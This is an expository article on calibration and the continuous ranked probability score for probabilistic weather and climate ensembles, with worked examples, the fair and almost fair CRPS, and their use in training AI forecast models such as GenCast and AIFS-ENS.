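# Calibration and the Continuous Ranked Probability Score in Evaluating Probabilistic Weather and Climate Models

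## What does it mean for an ensemble to be calibrated?

A probabilistic weather or climate model produces many versions of the atmosphere for the same situation. The set is called an ensemble, and each version is a member. A forecaster estimates probabilities by counting members, so if 35 of 50 members have rain in Lisbon on Thursday, the forecast chance of rain is 70%. The count is a meaningful probability only if the members behave like random draws from the predictive distribution, which is the distribution of outcomes that are still possible given what was known when the forecast was issued. An ensemble is calibrated, or reliable, when its probabilities match how often the predicted events occur.

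Weather services need ensembles because every forecast starts from an estimate. Instruments observe only part of the atmosphere, and the computer model only approximates its physics. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so small errors can grow into large ones within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts in 1979 with no measure of their uncertainty and produced its first ensemble in 1992, according to its *Fact sheet* on the subject. Its ensemble now has 51 members. One, the control, starts from the best available estimate of the atmosphere and runs an unperturbed model. The other 50 start from slightly different states and run slightly perturbed models.

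### What the members are samples of

A forecast ensemble is a set of samples of future weather given the recent past. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) models p(Xᵗ⁺¹ | Xᵗ, Xᵗ⁻¹), the distribution of the next global weather state given the current and previous ones. It samples a state 12 hours ahead, uses that state as input for the next step, and repeats until it has 30 steps, or 15 days. Each of these sequences is one ensemble member.

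The starting state is itself uncertain, and a second kind of ensemble samples that uncertainty. Data assimilation is the procedure that estimates the present state from observations and an earlier forecast. Its target is a posterior, the distribution of an unknown state given the observations. Hodyss and Morzfeld (2025), in *Using Diffusion Models to do Data Assimilation*, set it out with Bayes' rule for a state xₖ and observations y₁ to yₖ:

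p(xₖ | y₁, …, yₖ) ∝ p(yₖ | xₖ) · p(xₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The last factor, the prior, is the previous estimate after the forecast model has moved it forward in time. The middle factor is the probability of the newest observations if xₖ were the true state. Hodyss and Morzfeld note that an AI system can sample a different posterior from the same observations. If it learns from a long archive of past weather and then receives only the latest observations, its prior is climatology, the long-run distribution of weather for the place and season. Both posteriors can be correct, but the one that carries earlier observations forward is narrower because it uses more information.

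Samples can also supply detail. Downscaling models turn a coarse map into a fine one, and many fine maps fit the same coarse one. In *HiRO-ACE*, Perkins, Kwa and colleagues (2025) sample rainfall on a 3 km grid given wind and rain on a 100 km grid. In one case, a tropical cyclone near southern China appears on the coarse grid as a blob with a peak of about 300 mm of rain a day. The model generates a compact core above 500 mm a day with separate outer rainbands. The sample should be one of the storms that could have produced that blob, but it need not match the real storm band for band.

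Climate simulations make up the last group. The climate half of HiRO-ACE draws each six-hourly state conditional on the previous state and on boundary conditions such as sea surface temperature, and it runs for years. After a few weeks the starting weather no longer matters, so the run samples the weather that the boundary conditions allow. Perkins and colleagues also describe a model called cBottle that draws whole weather states given the time of day, the day of the year and the sea surface temperature, without stepping through time.

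In all four uses, a member is an entire map or a sequence of maps, so it is a draw from a joint distribution, the distribution of many quantities together. Most tests instead examine marginal distributions, each of which describes one quantity at one place and time. If two towns each have a 50% chance of rain, a planner cannot work out from the marginals alone how likely it is to rain in both at once.

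### The systems under comparison

The usual benchmark is ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which runs on the centre's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It has a grid spacing of about 9 km and forecasts up to 15 days ahead (Kocsis and Baran, 2026, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*). ECMWF creates the ensemble's spread by perturbing the initial conditions and adding random perturbations to the model as it runs (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*).

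GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model that starts each forecast step from random noise and refines it into a weather state. It learned from 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining a model with historical observations. DeepMind's later model FGN consists of four separately trained networks, and a new short vector of random numbers perturbs the network at every step. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained FGN on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a predictive distribution with one observed number.

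ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS-ENS, also injects noise into a neural network and was trained with a version of the CRPS. ECMWF (2025) announced its move into daily operation on 1 July 2025, and ECMWF upgraded it to version 2 on 12 May 2026. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that combines a conventional solver for the large-scale flow with learned components for small-scale processes such as clouds. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports both 15-day ensembles and simulations over several decades. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) notes that every member of NeuralGCM's ensemble version starts from the same unperturbed state, so all of its spread comes from random fields fed to the learned components.

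### The ideal, and why nobody can test it

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe forecasting as a game with nature. On each occasion t, nature picks a distribution Gₜ, the forecaster issues a distribution Fₜ, and the outcome is a single random draw from Gₜ. The ideal forecaster issues Fₜ = Gₜ every time.

We never observe the distribution Gₜ, only a single draw from it, because the atmosphere runs once, and a single draw is consistent with almost any distribution. If a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been perfect, since three in ten such days should be dry. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) conclude in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability* that forecasters can only check agreement over a collection of cases. Every test of calibration therefore pools cases over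 dates, and often over places too, so it can miss errors that cancel out.

Coverage, the fraction of cases in which the true value falls inside a forecast interval, is the simplest pooled test. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) take the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile of an ensemble, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. They call a model calibrated only if the coverage is right for all intervals at once, because an ensemble can have a correct 90% interval and a 50% interval that is much too narrow. The full range of an ensemble also has a known coverage. The true value can fall below all K members, above them all, or in one of the K − 1 gaps between them, and these K + 1 positions are equally likely if it is a draw from the same distribution as the members.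 Two of the positions lie outside the range, so Kocsis and Baran use (K − 1)/(K + 1) as the nominal coverage, which is about 96% for 50 members.

People who act on forecasts tend to care more about events, such as more than 10 mm of rain. To check the forecasts of such an event, we can take every occasion when the ensemble gave it a 70% chance and count how often it happened. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency for each forecast probability. Reliable forecasts put the points on the diagonal. Overconfident forecasts produce a flatter line, because events forecast as near certain happen less often than predicted and events forecast as near impossible happen more often.

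A small ensemble can also produce a flat line when it is reliable and needs no correction. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, generated 200,000 artificial cases in which the members and the outcome came from the same distribution, so the forecasts were reliable by construction. The line still flattened as the ensemble shrank from 250 members to 51 and then to 11. Suppose an ensemble has ten members, and the true probability of rain varies from case to case and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. When all ten members predict rain, they sometimes agree partly by chance, so the true probability in those cases averages 11/12, or 92%. Under the same assumption, when k of m members predict rain, it rains with frequency (k + 1)/(m + 2). The line then has a slope of m/(m + 2), which is 0.83 for ten members and 0.96 for 50.

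Exchangeability is the most general of the testable forms of calibration. The truth and the members are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same however they are shuffled, so that no statistical procedure could tell the truth from the members. According to Dirkson and Buehner, this requires that, over many cases, each member have the same mean and variance as the truth, and that two members correlate with each other as strongly as a member correlates with the truth. If members correlate at 0.7 with each other but only 0.5 with the truth, the ensemble is overconfident. Exchangeability also implies the patterns that rank histograms and the spread-skill ratio are used to check for, though those patterns can appear without it.

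### Calibrated and nearly useless

A forecaster can pass all of these tests without using any information about the current weather. Gneiting and colleagues show this with a toy model in which each day's weather situation sets an expected temperature μ, measured as a departure from the long-term average. Across days, μ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The actual temperature is then normal with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and issues the long-run distribution every day, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2.

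In their simulation of 10,000 days, both forecasters pass the coverage test. The last two columns below show coverage on particular kinds of day, which follows from the same set-up.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval, all days | Width of interval | Coverage when μ = 0 | Coverage when μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 90% | 90% |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 98% | 63% |

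The reliability diagram does not reveal the climatological forecaster's weakness either. Climatology gives a 16% probability every day to the temperature being more than 1.41 above normal. This happens on 16% of days, so the diagram has a single point, exactly on the diagonal. The ideal forecaster gives the same event a probability of 72% on a day with μ = 2 and well under 0.1% on a day with μ = −2. Members drawn from climatology are even exchangeable with the truth, because they have the same mean and variance as the truth and are uncorrelated both with it and with each other.

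The climatological forecaster lacks sharpness, which is the narrowness of the predictive distribution regardless of the outcome. Sharpness alone is not enough, because a narrow distribution can be wrong. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose that forecasters make their distributions as sharp as possible subject to calibration. A score such as the CRPS penalizes both poor calibration and lack of sharpness. In the toy atmosphere, it averages 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.78 for climatology, where lower is better. Climatology is still a useful reference, because a forecast that cannot beat it adds nothing to the historical record.

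The aim has a weakness, which Gneiting and colleagues identify themselves. If "calibrated" means only that coverage is right over the pooled cases, the sharpest calibrated forecast need not be the ideal one. In an example based on their construction, half of all days are unsettled, with a true standard deviation of 1, and half are settled, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The ideal 90% intervals are ±1.64 and ±0.41. Another forecaster issues ±1.31 on unsettled days and ±0.65 on settled ones. These intervals contain the outcome 81% of the time on unsettled days and 99% on settled days, which averages to 90%, and the construction gives the right pooled coverage at every other level too. Yet this forecaster is sharper than the ideal one, with an average interval width of 1.96 against 2.06.

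Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that the aim does single out the ideal forecaster if calibration must hold within many subsets of the cases, not only over all of them. Sorting the toy days into settled and unsettled is enough to reveal the 81% and the 99%, just as sorting by μ reveals that the climatological forecaster is miscalibrated. With real weather, somebody has to choose how to sort the cases, and every split leaves fewer in each group.

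## What does the CRPS measure?

A forecaster can improve coverage by widening every interval, or sharpness by narrowing them, so neither measure is enough on its own to judge a forecast. The CRPS combines the two in a single number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe it as the most popular score in meteorology for real-valued variables, such as temperature.

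### From one threshold to all of them

The CRPS builds on the Brier score for yes-or-no events, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives probability p to the temperature staying at or below 19 degrees, the Brier score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, shows what goes wrong without the square. Take an event with a true chance of 0.4 and score it with the plain gap |p − o|. The honest forecast of 0.4 has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A forecast of 0 has an expected score of 0.40, which is better, so the forecaster gains by calling a fairly likely event impossible. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast averages 0.24 and the forecast of 0 averages 0.40. In general, if the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

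(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first part, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. A score is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper.

A temperature forecast covers every possible threshold. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the temperature is at or below x, a function that statisticians call the cumulative distribution function. For an ensemble, F(x) is the share of members at or below x, so it rises in steps from 0 to 1. Once the observation y is in, the outcome at each threshold is also known. It is 0 for thresholds below y and 1 from y upwards, which the notation 1{x ≥ y} expresses. The CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds:

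CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Suppose an ensemble's three members forecast 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and the observed temperature is 21. The gap between the two curves changes only at these four temperatures, so the integral is a sum of rectangles.

| Thresholds | Forecast probability | Outcome | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 2 | 0.222 |
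| 20 to 21 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 1 | 0.444 |
| 21 to 23 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 2 | 0.222 |

The score is 8/9 of a degree, or about 0.889. Thresholds below 18 and above 23 add nothing, because all the members fall on the same side of them as the observation. The squared gap has no units and the width is in degrees, so the score has the same units as the variable, which would be millimetres for rainfall.

### Distance to the observation and distance between members

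The same number comes from distances, without any thresholds. The distance between two values a and b is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them, so

|a − b| = ∫ (1{x ≥ a} − 1{x ≥ b})² dx

Now let X be a random draw from the forecast, which for an ensemble means a member picked at random. At any threshold x, the quantity 1{x ≥ X} equals 1 with probability F(x) and 0 otherwise. Its mean is F(x) and its variance is F(x)(1 − F(x)). The average squared gap between a random quantity and a fixed number is the squared gap from the mean plus the variance. Taking 1{x ≥ y} as the fixed number and integrating gives the mean distance from the forecast to the observation, with E standing for an average over draws:

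E|X − y| = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx + ∫ F(x)(1 − F(x)) dx

The first integral is the CRPS. To remove the second, take another independent draw X′. The squared difference between 1{x ≥ X} and 1{x ≥ X′} averages twice the variance, so half the mean distance between two draws is exactly the unwanted integral. Therefore

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

In the example, the members lie 3, 1 and 2 degrees from the observation, so the first term, the mean of these distances, is 2. The second term is half the mean distance between members over all nine ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. These distances add up to 20, so their mean is 2.222 and the second term is 1.111. Subtracting it from the first term again gives 0.889. Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, prove that the two calculations agree for any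 finite ensemble. Because a member paired with itself always has distance zero, the standard CRPS depends on the number of members, which the fair CRPS corrects for.

With one member, F is a single step, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. In this example, a single forecast of 20 degrees would score 1 degree. An ensemble's average CRPS is therefore on the same scale as a conventional forecast's mean absolute error, so the two can be compared directly, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

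Without the spread term, the score would not be proper. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, a 2025 memo from ECMWF, describes the score as the area between the forecast curve and the step at the observation, but the gap between them has to be squared first. The plain area in the example is 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2, which is the mean distance to the observation, without the spread term. Zamo and Naveau show that a score based on the plain area is best, on average, when every member equals the median of the distribution. An ensemble of identical members gives no information about uncertainty, and the plain gap |p − o| has the same fault.

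A single day's score can still favour the overconfident forecast, because propriety concerns averages over many outcomes. The mean of the three members, 20.33 degrees, would score 0.667 if issued alone, which is better than the ensemble's 0.889.

### The same score from quantiles

A third calculation runs over probability levels instead of temperatures. The forecast quantile at level τ, written q below, is the value that the outcome has probability τ of not exceeding. The quantile score is

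- 2τ(y − q) if the outcome y is above q
- 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below

At τ = 0.9, the penalty per degree is nine times as large when the outcome exceeds the quantile as when it falls short. The expected penalty is lowest when the outcome has a 10% chance of being higher, as it should for a 90% quantile. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, connect scores of this kind to the newsboy problem, in which a vendor decides how many papers to order when a lost sale and an unsold copy have different costs.

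The CRPS is the quantile score averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. In the example, the quantile is 18 for levels up to 1/3, 20 for levels up to 2/3, and 23 above that. These three ranges contribute 1/3, 1/3 and 2/9, which again add up to 8/9. The two calculations agree because both cover the same region between the forecast curve and the step. For a threshold below the observation, the squared gap F(x)² equals the integral of 2τ over all levels up to F(x). Integrating over temperature first, at a fixed level τ, gives 2τ times the distance from the quantile to the observation. The same argument applies above the observation.

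An interval forecast is a pair of quantiles, so quantile scores can also reveal flawed intervals that happen to have the right coverage. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a process whose variance changes from step to step and used each of three methods to issue 100,000 forecasts of a 95% interval. They scored each interval by its width plus 40 times the distance from the interval to any outcome that fell outside it. This score is proportional to the sum of the two quantile scores.

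| Recipe | Coverage | Average width | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Long-run distribution every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

In the example of settled and unsettled days, the third recipe saves width by shrinking the interval to a single point when the uncertainty is highest. An evaluator who looked for the narrowest intervals with correct coverage would choose it. The true distribution gets the best CRPS, so the score avoids this problem with maximizing sharpness subject to calibration.

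### Why the true distribution wins on average

Strict propriety of the CRPS follows from the result for the Brier score. Let G be the true distribution of the outcome. At threshold x, the forecast probability is F(x) and the true probability is G(x), so the expected Brier score there is (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)). Integrating over thresholds gives the expected CRPS:

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx

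The second integral depends only on the true distribution G. The first is zero if F = G. If F and G differ at some x, they also differ on a small interval just above x, because cumulative distribution functions are right-continuous, so the first integral is positive. The true distribution alone therefore has the lowest expected score. This argument requires the second integral to be finite, which it is whenever G has a finite mean. Matheson and Winkler had found the two parts by 1973 and described the first as rewarding honesty and the second as rewarding sharpness.

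When two forecasters face the same cases, the second integral cancels from the difference between their average scores, so the difference measures how much further one of them is from the truth. In the toy atmosphere of the previous section, the exact expected scores are 0.564 for the ideal forecaster and 0.798 for climatology (the simulation of 10,000 days gave 0.78). The gap of 0.234 is climatology's average squared distance from the true distribution. A third forecaster, who knows each day's expected temperature but issues it as a single number with no uncertainty, also scores exactly 0.798, so claiming certainty worsens the score as much as ignoring the weather situation does. The two scores are equal only because the predictable and unpredictable parts of the temperature have equal variance in this example.

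In the real atmosphere the true distribution G is unknown, so the lowest attainable score is too, and an average CRPS of 1.2 degrees does not by itself show whether the forecasts are calibrated. Statisticians can split the average into estimated parts, including one for miscalibration, as Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024) do in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*.

An "incredibly wide" ensemble, a case raised in the ECMWF memo, does not get a very low CRPS. The distance form subtracts a term that grows as the ensemble widens, but widening the ensemble also moves its members away from the observation. The distance between two members is never more than the sum of their distances to the observation, so half the mean distance between members can never exceed the mean distance to the observation, and the CRPS is never negative. It is zero only if every member sits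 exactly on the observation. Otherwise, some pairs of members fall on the same side of the observation, and the distance between them is less than the sum of their distances to it.

The table shows how the balance shifts as the forecast's standard deviation varies, when the outcome is normal with standard deviation 1 and the forecast has the correct mean.

| Forecast standard deviation | Mean distance to the observation | Half the mean distance between members | Expected CRPS |
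|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.798 | 0 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 0.892 | 0.282 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 1.128 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 1.784 | 1.128 | 0.656 |
| 10 | 8.019 | 5.642 | 2.377 |

For very wide forecasts, each extra unit of standard deviation adds about 0.80 to the first term but only 0.56 to the second, which is subtracted, so the score keeps getting worse. Stretching the three-member ensemble tenfold around its mean also worsens its score. The members move to −3, 17 and 47 degrees, and the score rises from 0.889 to 18 − 11.11 = 6.89.

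### The normal distribution

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution. With z = (y − μ)/σ, φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative distribution function,

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the CRPS is 0.234σ if the observation equals the mean, 0.602σ if it is one standard deviation away, and 1.453σ if it is two away. A perfect forecast, in which the outcome really is drawn from the stated distribution, averages σ/√π, or about 0.564σ. If a temperature has an unpredictable standard deviation of 2 degrees, perfect forecasts of it therefore average 1.13 degrees, and only a system that uses more information can average less.

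When a normal forecast misses by a large amount, the CRPS is close to the absolute error minus 0.564σ, so it grows in proportion to the miss. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the observed value, and for a normal forecast it grows with the square of the miss. It also requires a density, which a raw ensemble does not have and which rainfall forecasts lack at zero because they give a dry day a positive probability. The CRPS requires only the cumulative distribution function F. It also improves when a forecast places probability near the outcome, while the logarithmic score depends only on the density exactly at the outcome.

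Gneiting and Raftery compared several scores on forecasts of sea-level pressure. They matched 16,015 observations with 48-hour forecasts over the North American Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, produced by a five-member ensemble at the University of Washington. The ensemble mean had a root-mean-square error of 3.30 millibars, while the typical spread of the members was 2.13. The error was 1.55 times the spread, which indicated that the ensemble was too narrow. Gneiting and Raftery replaced each ensemble with a normal distribution centered on its mean, multiplied its standard deviation by a factor, and looked for the factor with the best average score.

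| Score | Proper? | Best factor |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Yes | 1.62 |
| Spherical score | Yes | 1.84 |
| Quadratic score | Yes | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | Yes | 2.41 |
| Forecast density at the observed value | No | 0.05 |
| Forecast probability within 1 millibar of it | No | 0.02 |

The two improper scores favour forecasts with almost no uncertainty, even though the ensemble was already overconfident. Both scores look reasonable, and forecasters had used the last one to assess ensembles. The proper scores all favour more spread, but the amount differs between them. The logarithmic score favours the most because the five members nearly coincided on some days, and it penalises a miss on such a day extremely heavily.

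A proper score guarantees only that the true distribution scores best on average. None of the distributions that Gneiting and Raftery tried was exactly right, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. A system that leads on the CRPS is better by one reasonable measure of distance from the truth, but a user who cares mostly about rare events may want a different measure.

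### Skill against a reference

A raw CRPS mixes the quality of the forecasts with the difficulty of the task. A tropical island, where temperatures barely change, will have low scores under almost any forecast. Meteorologists therefore often report a skill score, which relates the average CRPS to that of a reference forecast for the same cases:

skill = 1 − (average CRPS of the forecast) / (average CRPS of the reference)

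A perfect forecast, which puts all its probability on the value that occurs, has a skill of 1. A forecast that scores the same as the reference, usually climatology, has a skill of 0, and one that scores worse has a negative skill.

The choice of reference can greatly change the result. Suppose a calibrated normal forecast has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so its average CRPS is 1.13 degrees. The references below are also calibrated and normal, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

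| Reference | Standard deviation | CRPS | Skill of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology of the whole year | 8 | 4.51 | 75% |
| Climatology for the date | 4 | 2.26 | 50% |
| Previous version of the forecast system | 2.2 | 1.24 | 9% |

The forecast is the same in every row, so a percentage of CRPS skill means little unless the reader knows the reference. The forecast removes three quarters of the first reference's error, but half of that error came only from ignoring the season. A 9% gain over the previous version could represent years of work. Comparisons between places need similar care. At a tropical station where the standard deviation is 1 degree for climatology and 0.8 degrees for the forecast, the CRPS is 0.45, far below 1.13, yet the skill against climatology is only 20%.

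Dividing by the reference score can also destroy propriety, a problem that Gneiting and Raftery raise for skill scores in general. For example, suppose an event has a true chance of 40% today and climatology gives it 10%. Climatology's Brier score is then 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. If an evaluator computes the skill separately for each day and averages the results, days without the event count for far more, because the evaluator divides their scores by 0.01. The forecaster then gets the best expected skill by stating a probability of 0.8% instead of 40%. The remedy is to average both scores over all cases and then divide once. Some incentive to hedge remains, but Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier skill score it becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Gneiting and Raftery expect that similar arguments may hold for other proper scores.

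### Where the score came from

According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956. The CRPS grew out of attempts to get people to state their beliefs honestly. Matheson and Winkler wanted to reward an expert for a whole probability distribution instead of a few separate probabilities. In a 1973 report, they proposed applying a two-outcome score at every threshold and integrating over the thresholds, with the option of giving more weight to those of special interest. They published the method in Matheson and Winkler (1976), *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, which is now the standard citation. A footnote in the 1973 report credits Brown with an apparently equivalent rule, reached by a different approach. In workshop slides from 2004, Gneiting still called the score's origins unclear and listed papers from 1977 and 1985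 beside the one from 1976.

Weather forecasters adopted the CRPS slowly, partly because its integral was awkward to evaluate. In 2000, Hersbach showed how to compute the score directly from a finite ensemble and how to split its average into parts. In a 2005 report that became a journal article in 2007, Gneiting and Raftery introduced forecasters to the distance form, gave the formula for normal distributions, and extended the score to several variables at once as the energy score. Their signs are the reverse of those used here because they define the score so that higher is better. Most later work uses this section's convention, in which lower scores are better.

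The distance form also made the CRPS suitable for training neural networks such as FGN and AIFS-ENS, since it needs only samples and simple arithmetic. Training ensembles are small because every extra member takes computing time. Roberts (2026) notes in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* that the standard CRPS rewards overconfidence in a finite ensemble.

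## How does the number of members change the score?

A finite ensemble only estimates the predictive distribution that its members come from. The standard CRPS scores that estimate, so the score gets worse as the ensemble shrinks, even if the model stays the same.

### The penalty for a small ensemble

Suppose an ensemble has M members, each drawn independently from a predictive distribution F. The standard CRPS subtracts half the mean distance between members, but M of the M² ordered pairs match a member with itself, which shrinks that mean by a factor of (M − 1)/M. The score therefore has an expected value of

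CRPS(F) + E|X − X′| / (2M)

where CRPS(F) is the expected score of the full distribution and X and X′ are two different members. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, derived this result. They point out that the extra term does not depend on the observations, only on the ensemble's size and spread.

If the ensemble is perfect, the observation is one more draw from F. A member is then as far from the observation, on average, as from another member, and CRPS(F) is half that distance. The extra term becomes CRPS(F)/M, so the standard CRPS is too high by a factor of 1 + 1/M. This holds for any distribution F. For a perfect normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the expected scores are:

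| Members | Expected standard CRPS | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.846 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.621 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.575 | 2% |
| Unlimited | 0.564 | 0 |

A 50-member ensemble thus beats a 10-member ensemble from the same model by about 7%.

Real ensembles are not perfect, so Leutbecher (2017) checked the factor in *Ensemble size* using 200-member forecasts that ECMWF ran for 92 days in the summer of 2016. For winds, temperature and pressure patterns above the surface outside the tropics, the excess stayed close to 1/M for ensembles of 2 to 200 members. Going from 50 members to 100 improves the CRPS by about 1%, and cutting from 50 to 20 worsens it by about 3%. Rare events need more members. In Leutbecher's simulations with a normal distribution, the quantile score at the 98% level was 7% worse with 50 members than with an unlimited number, and 2% worse with 200.

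### The fair CRPS

The penalty also affects which forecast scores best. In *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, Ferro gives the example of a one-member ensemble and an event that has a 25% chance. If the member is drawn at random with the correct probability, it shows the event a quarter of the time and has an expected Brier score of 3/8. A member that never shows the event has an expected score of 1/4, which is better. The standard CRPS has the same bias. If the outcome is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a two-member ensemble gets its best expected score when its members are drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.38.

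Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value is best when the members come from the same distribution as the observation. For the CRPS, the fix is to leave out the pairs that match a member with itself and average over the remaining M(M − 1):

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The expected value of the fair CRPS is CRPS(F) for any ensemble of two or more members. With one member the score is undefined, because there is no pair of members to compare. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for climate models that uses the fair CRPS, recommends about ten members because larger ensembles separate good models from bad ones more reliably.

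In the earlier example, with members of 18, 20 and 23 degrees and an observation of 21, the fair CRPS is 2 − 20/12 = 0.333, compared with 0.889 for the standard version.

Looking at each threshold gives the same number. If k of the M members are on the wrong side of a threshold, that threshold contributes (k/M)² to the standard CRPS and k(k − 1)/(M(M − 1)) to the fair CRPS. The fair contribution is the share of pairs in which both members are wrong. In the example, two members are wrong only between 20 and 21 degrees. They form one of the three possible pairs, and the interval is 1 degree wide, so it contributes 1/3. Only one member is wrong between 18 and 20 and between 21 and 23, so those intervals add nothing to the fair CRPS.

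Ferro shows that a fair score must not penalize an ensemble for a single wrong member, although this seems odd. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 1% chance. An ensemble that reflects this belief will occasionally include a member with the event, and usually the event will not happen. If the score penalized the ensemble for that member, the forecaster would score better by never including the event.

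The standard CRPS is still the right choice for people who make decisions from an ensemble, because they have only its members, not the distribution behind them. The scoringrules manual page *Ensemble forecasts* gives this as the reason why the software library uses the standard version by default. However, the members that score best under it are evenly spaced quantiles rather than random draws. Ferro cites a result by Bröcker that the ideal quantile levels are (i − ½)/M for i from 1 to M. The fair CRPS is better for judging the model that generates the members, or for comparing ensembles of different sizes. It also allows testing with less computation, and Leutbecher suggests that two to four members may be enough for standard development tests.

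### A weakness in training

Developers train AI models with small ensembles. At those sizes, the standard CRPS would lead a model to produce far too little spread, so developers prefer the fair version. Lang and colleagues trained a coarse version of AIFS-CRPS, the research model behind ECMWF's AI ensemble, with four members and a finer version with two.

The fair CRPS has its own problem, which is that it does not penalize a lone wrong member. If the observation is 21 degrees and the members are 21, 21 and 40, at most one member is on the wrong side of any threshold, so the score is 0. The score would also be 0 if the third member were 21 or 400, so training does not constrain that member. The problem is more common with two members, because any pair that brackets the observation scores 0, whether the members are 20 and 22 or 0 and 42.

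Averaged over many independent draws, the fair CRPS still favours the right distribution. But Lang and colleagues warn that the problem is more likely in practice because AI developers train with low-precision numbers, which makes exact ties more common. Their remedy is the almost fair CRPS, a mixture of the two scores:

almost fair CRPS = α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × standard CRPS

They set α to 0.95. The members 21, 21 and 40 then score 0.106 instead of 0, so training moves the 40 back toward the other two. The members 18, 20 and 23 still score worse, at 0.361.

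The mixture brings back a little of the bias towards narrow ensembles. The table shows the spread that gives the best expected score when the outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The values for the standard CRPS with 2, 4 and 8 members come from Ferro, and the rest follow from the same calculation.

| Members | Standard CRPS | Almost fair CRPS, α = 0.95 | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
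| 2 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1 |

Even with two members, the almost fair score reduces the spread by only about 5%. Other developers have adopted it with the same α. *IRENE* (2026), a model that forecasts rainfall over Italy from radar images, uses it with ten members. Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues (2026) apply the same mixture in *DLESyM-Ocean* to a version of the score that compares small patches of the ocean instead of single points. They train with two members and report that the problems of the fully fair version make training worse.

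### Fairness requires independent members

The fair CRPS can also be gamed to give a worthless forecast a perfect score. Suppose a two-member system always issues one member at −50 degrees and the other at 60. Every temperature that occurs lies between them, so the fair CRPS is 0 every day. If the system instead drew each member independently from those two values, both members would have the same value half the time, and the average score for an observation of 21 degrees would be 27.5.

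The fair CRPS is fair only if the members are independent draws given the starting state. All members may be warm on a warm day because they start from the same weather. But once the starting state is fixed, one member must not carry any information about another.

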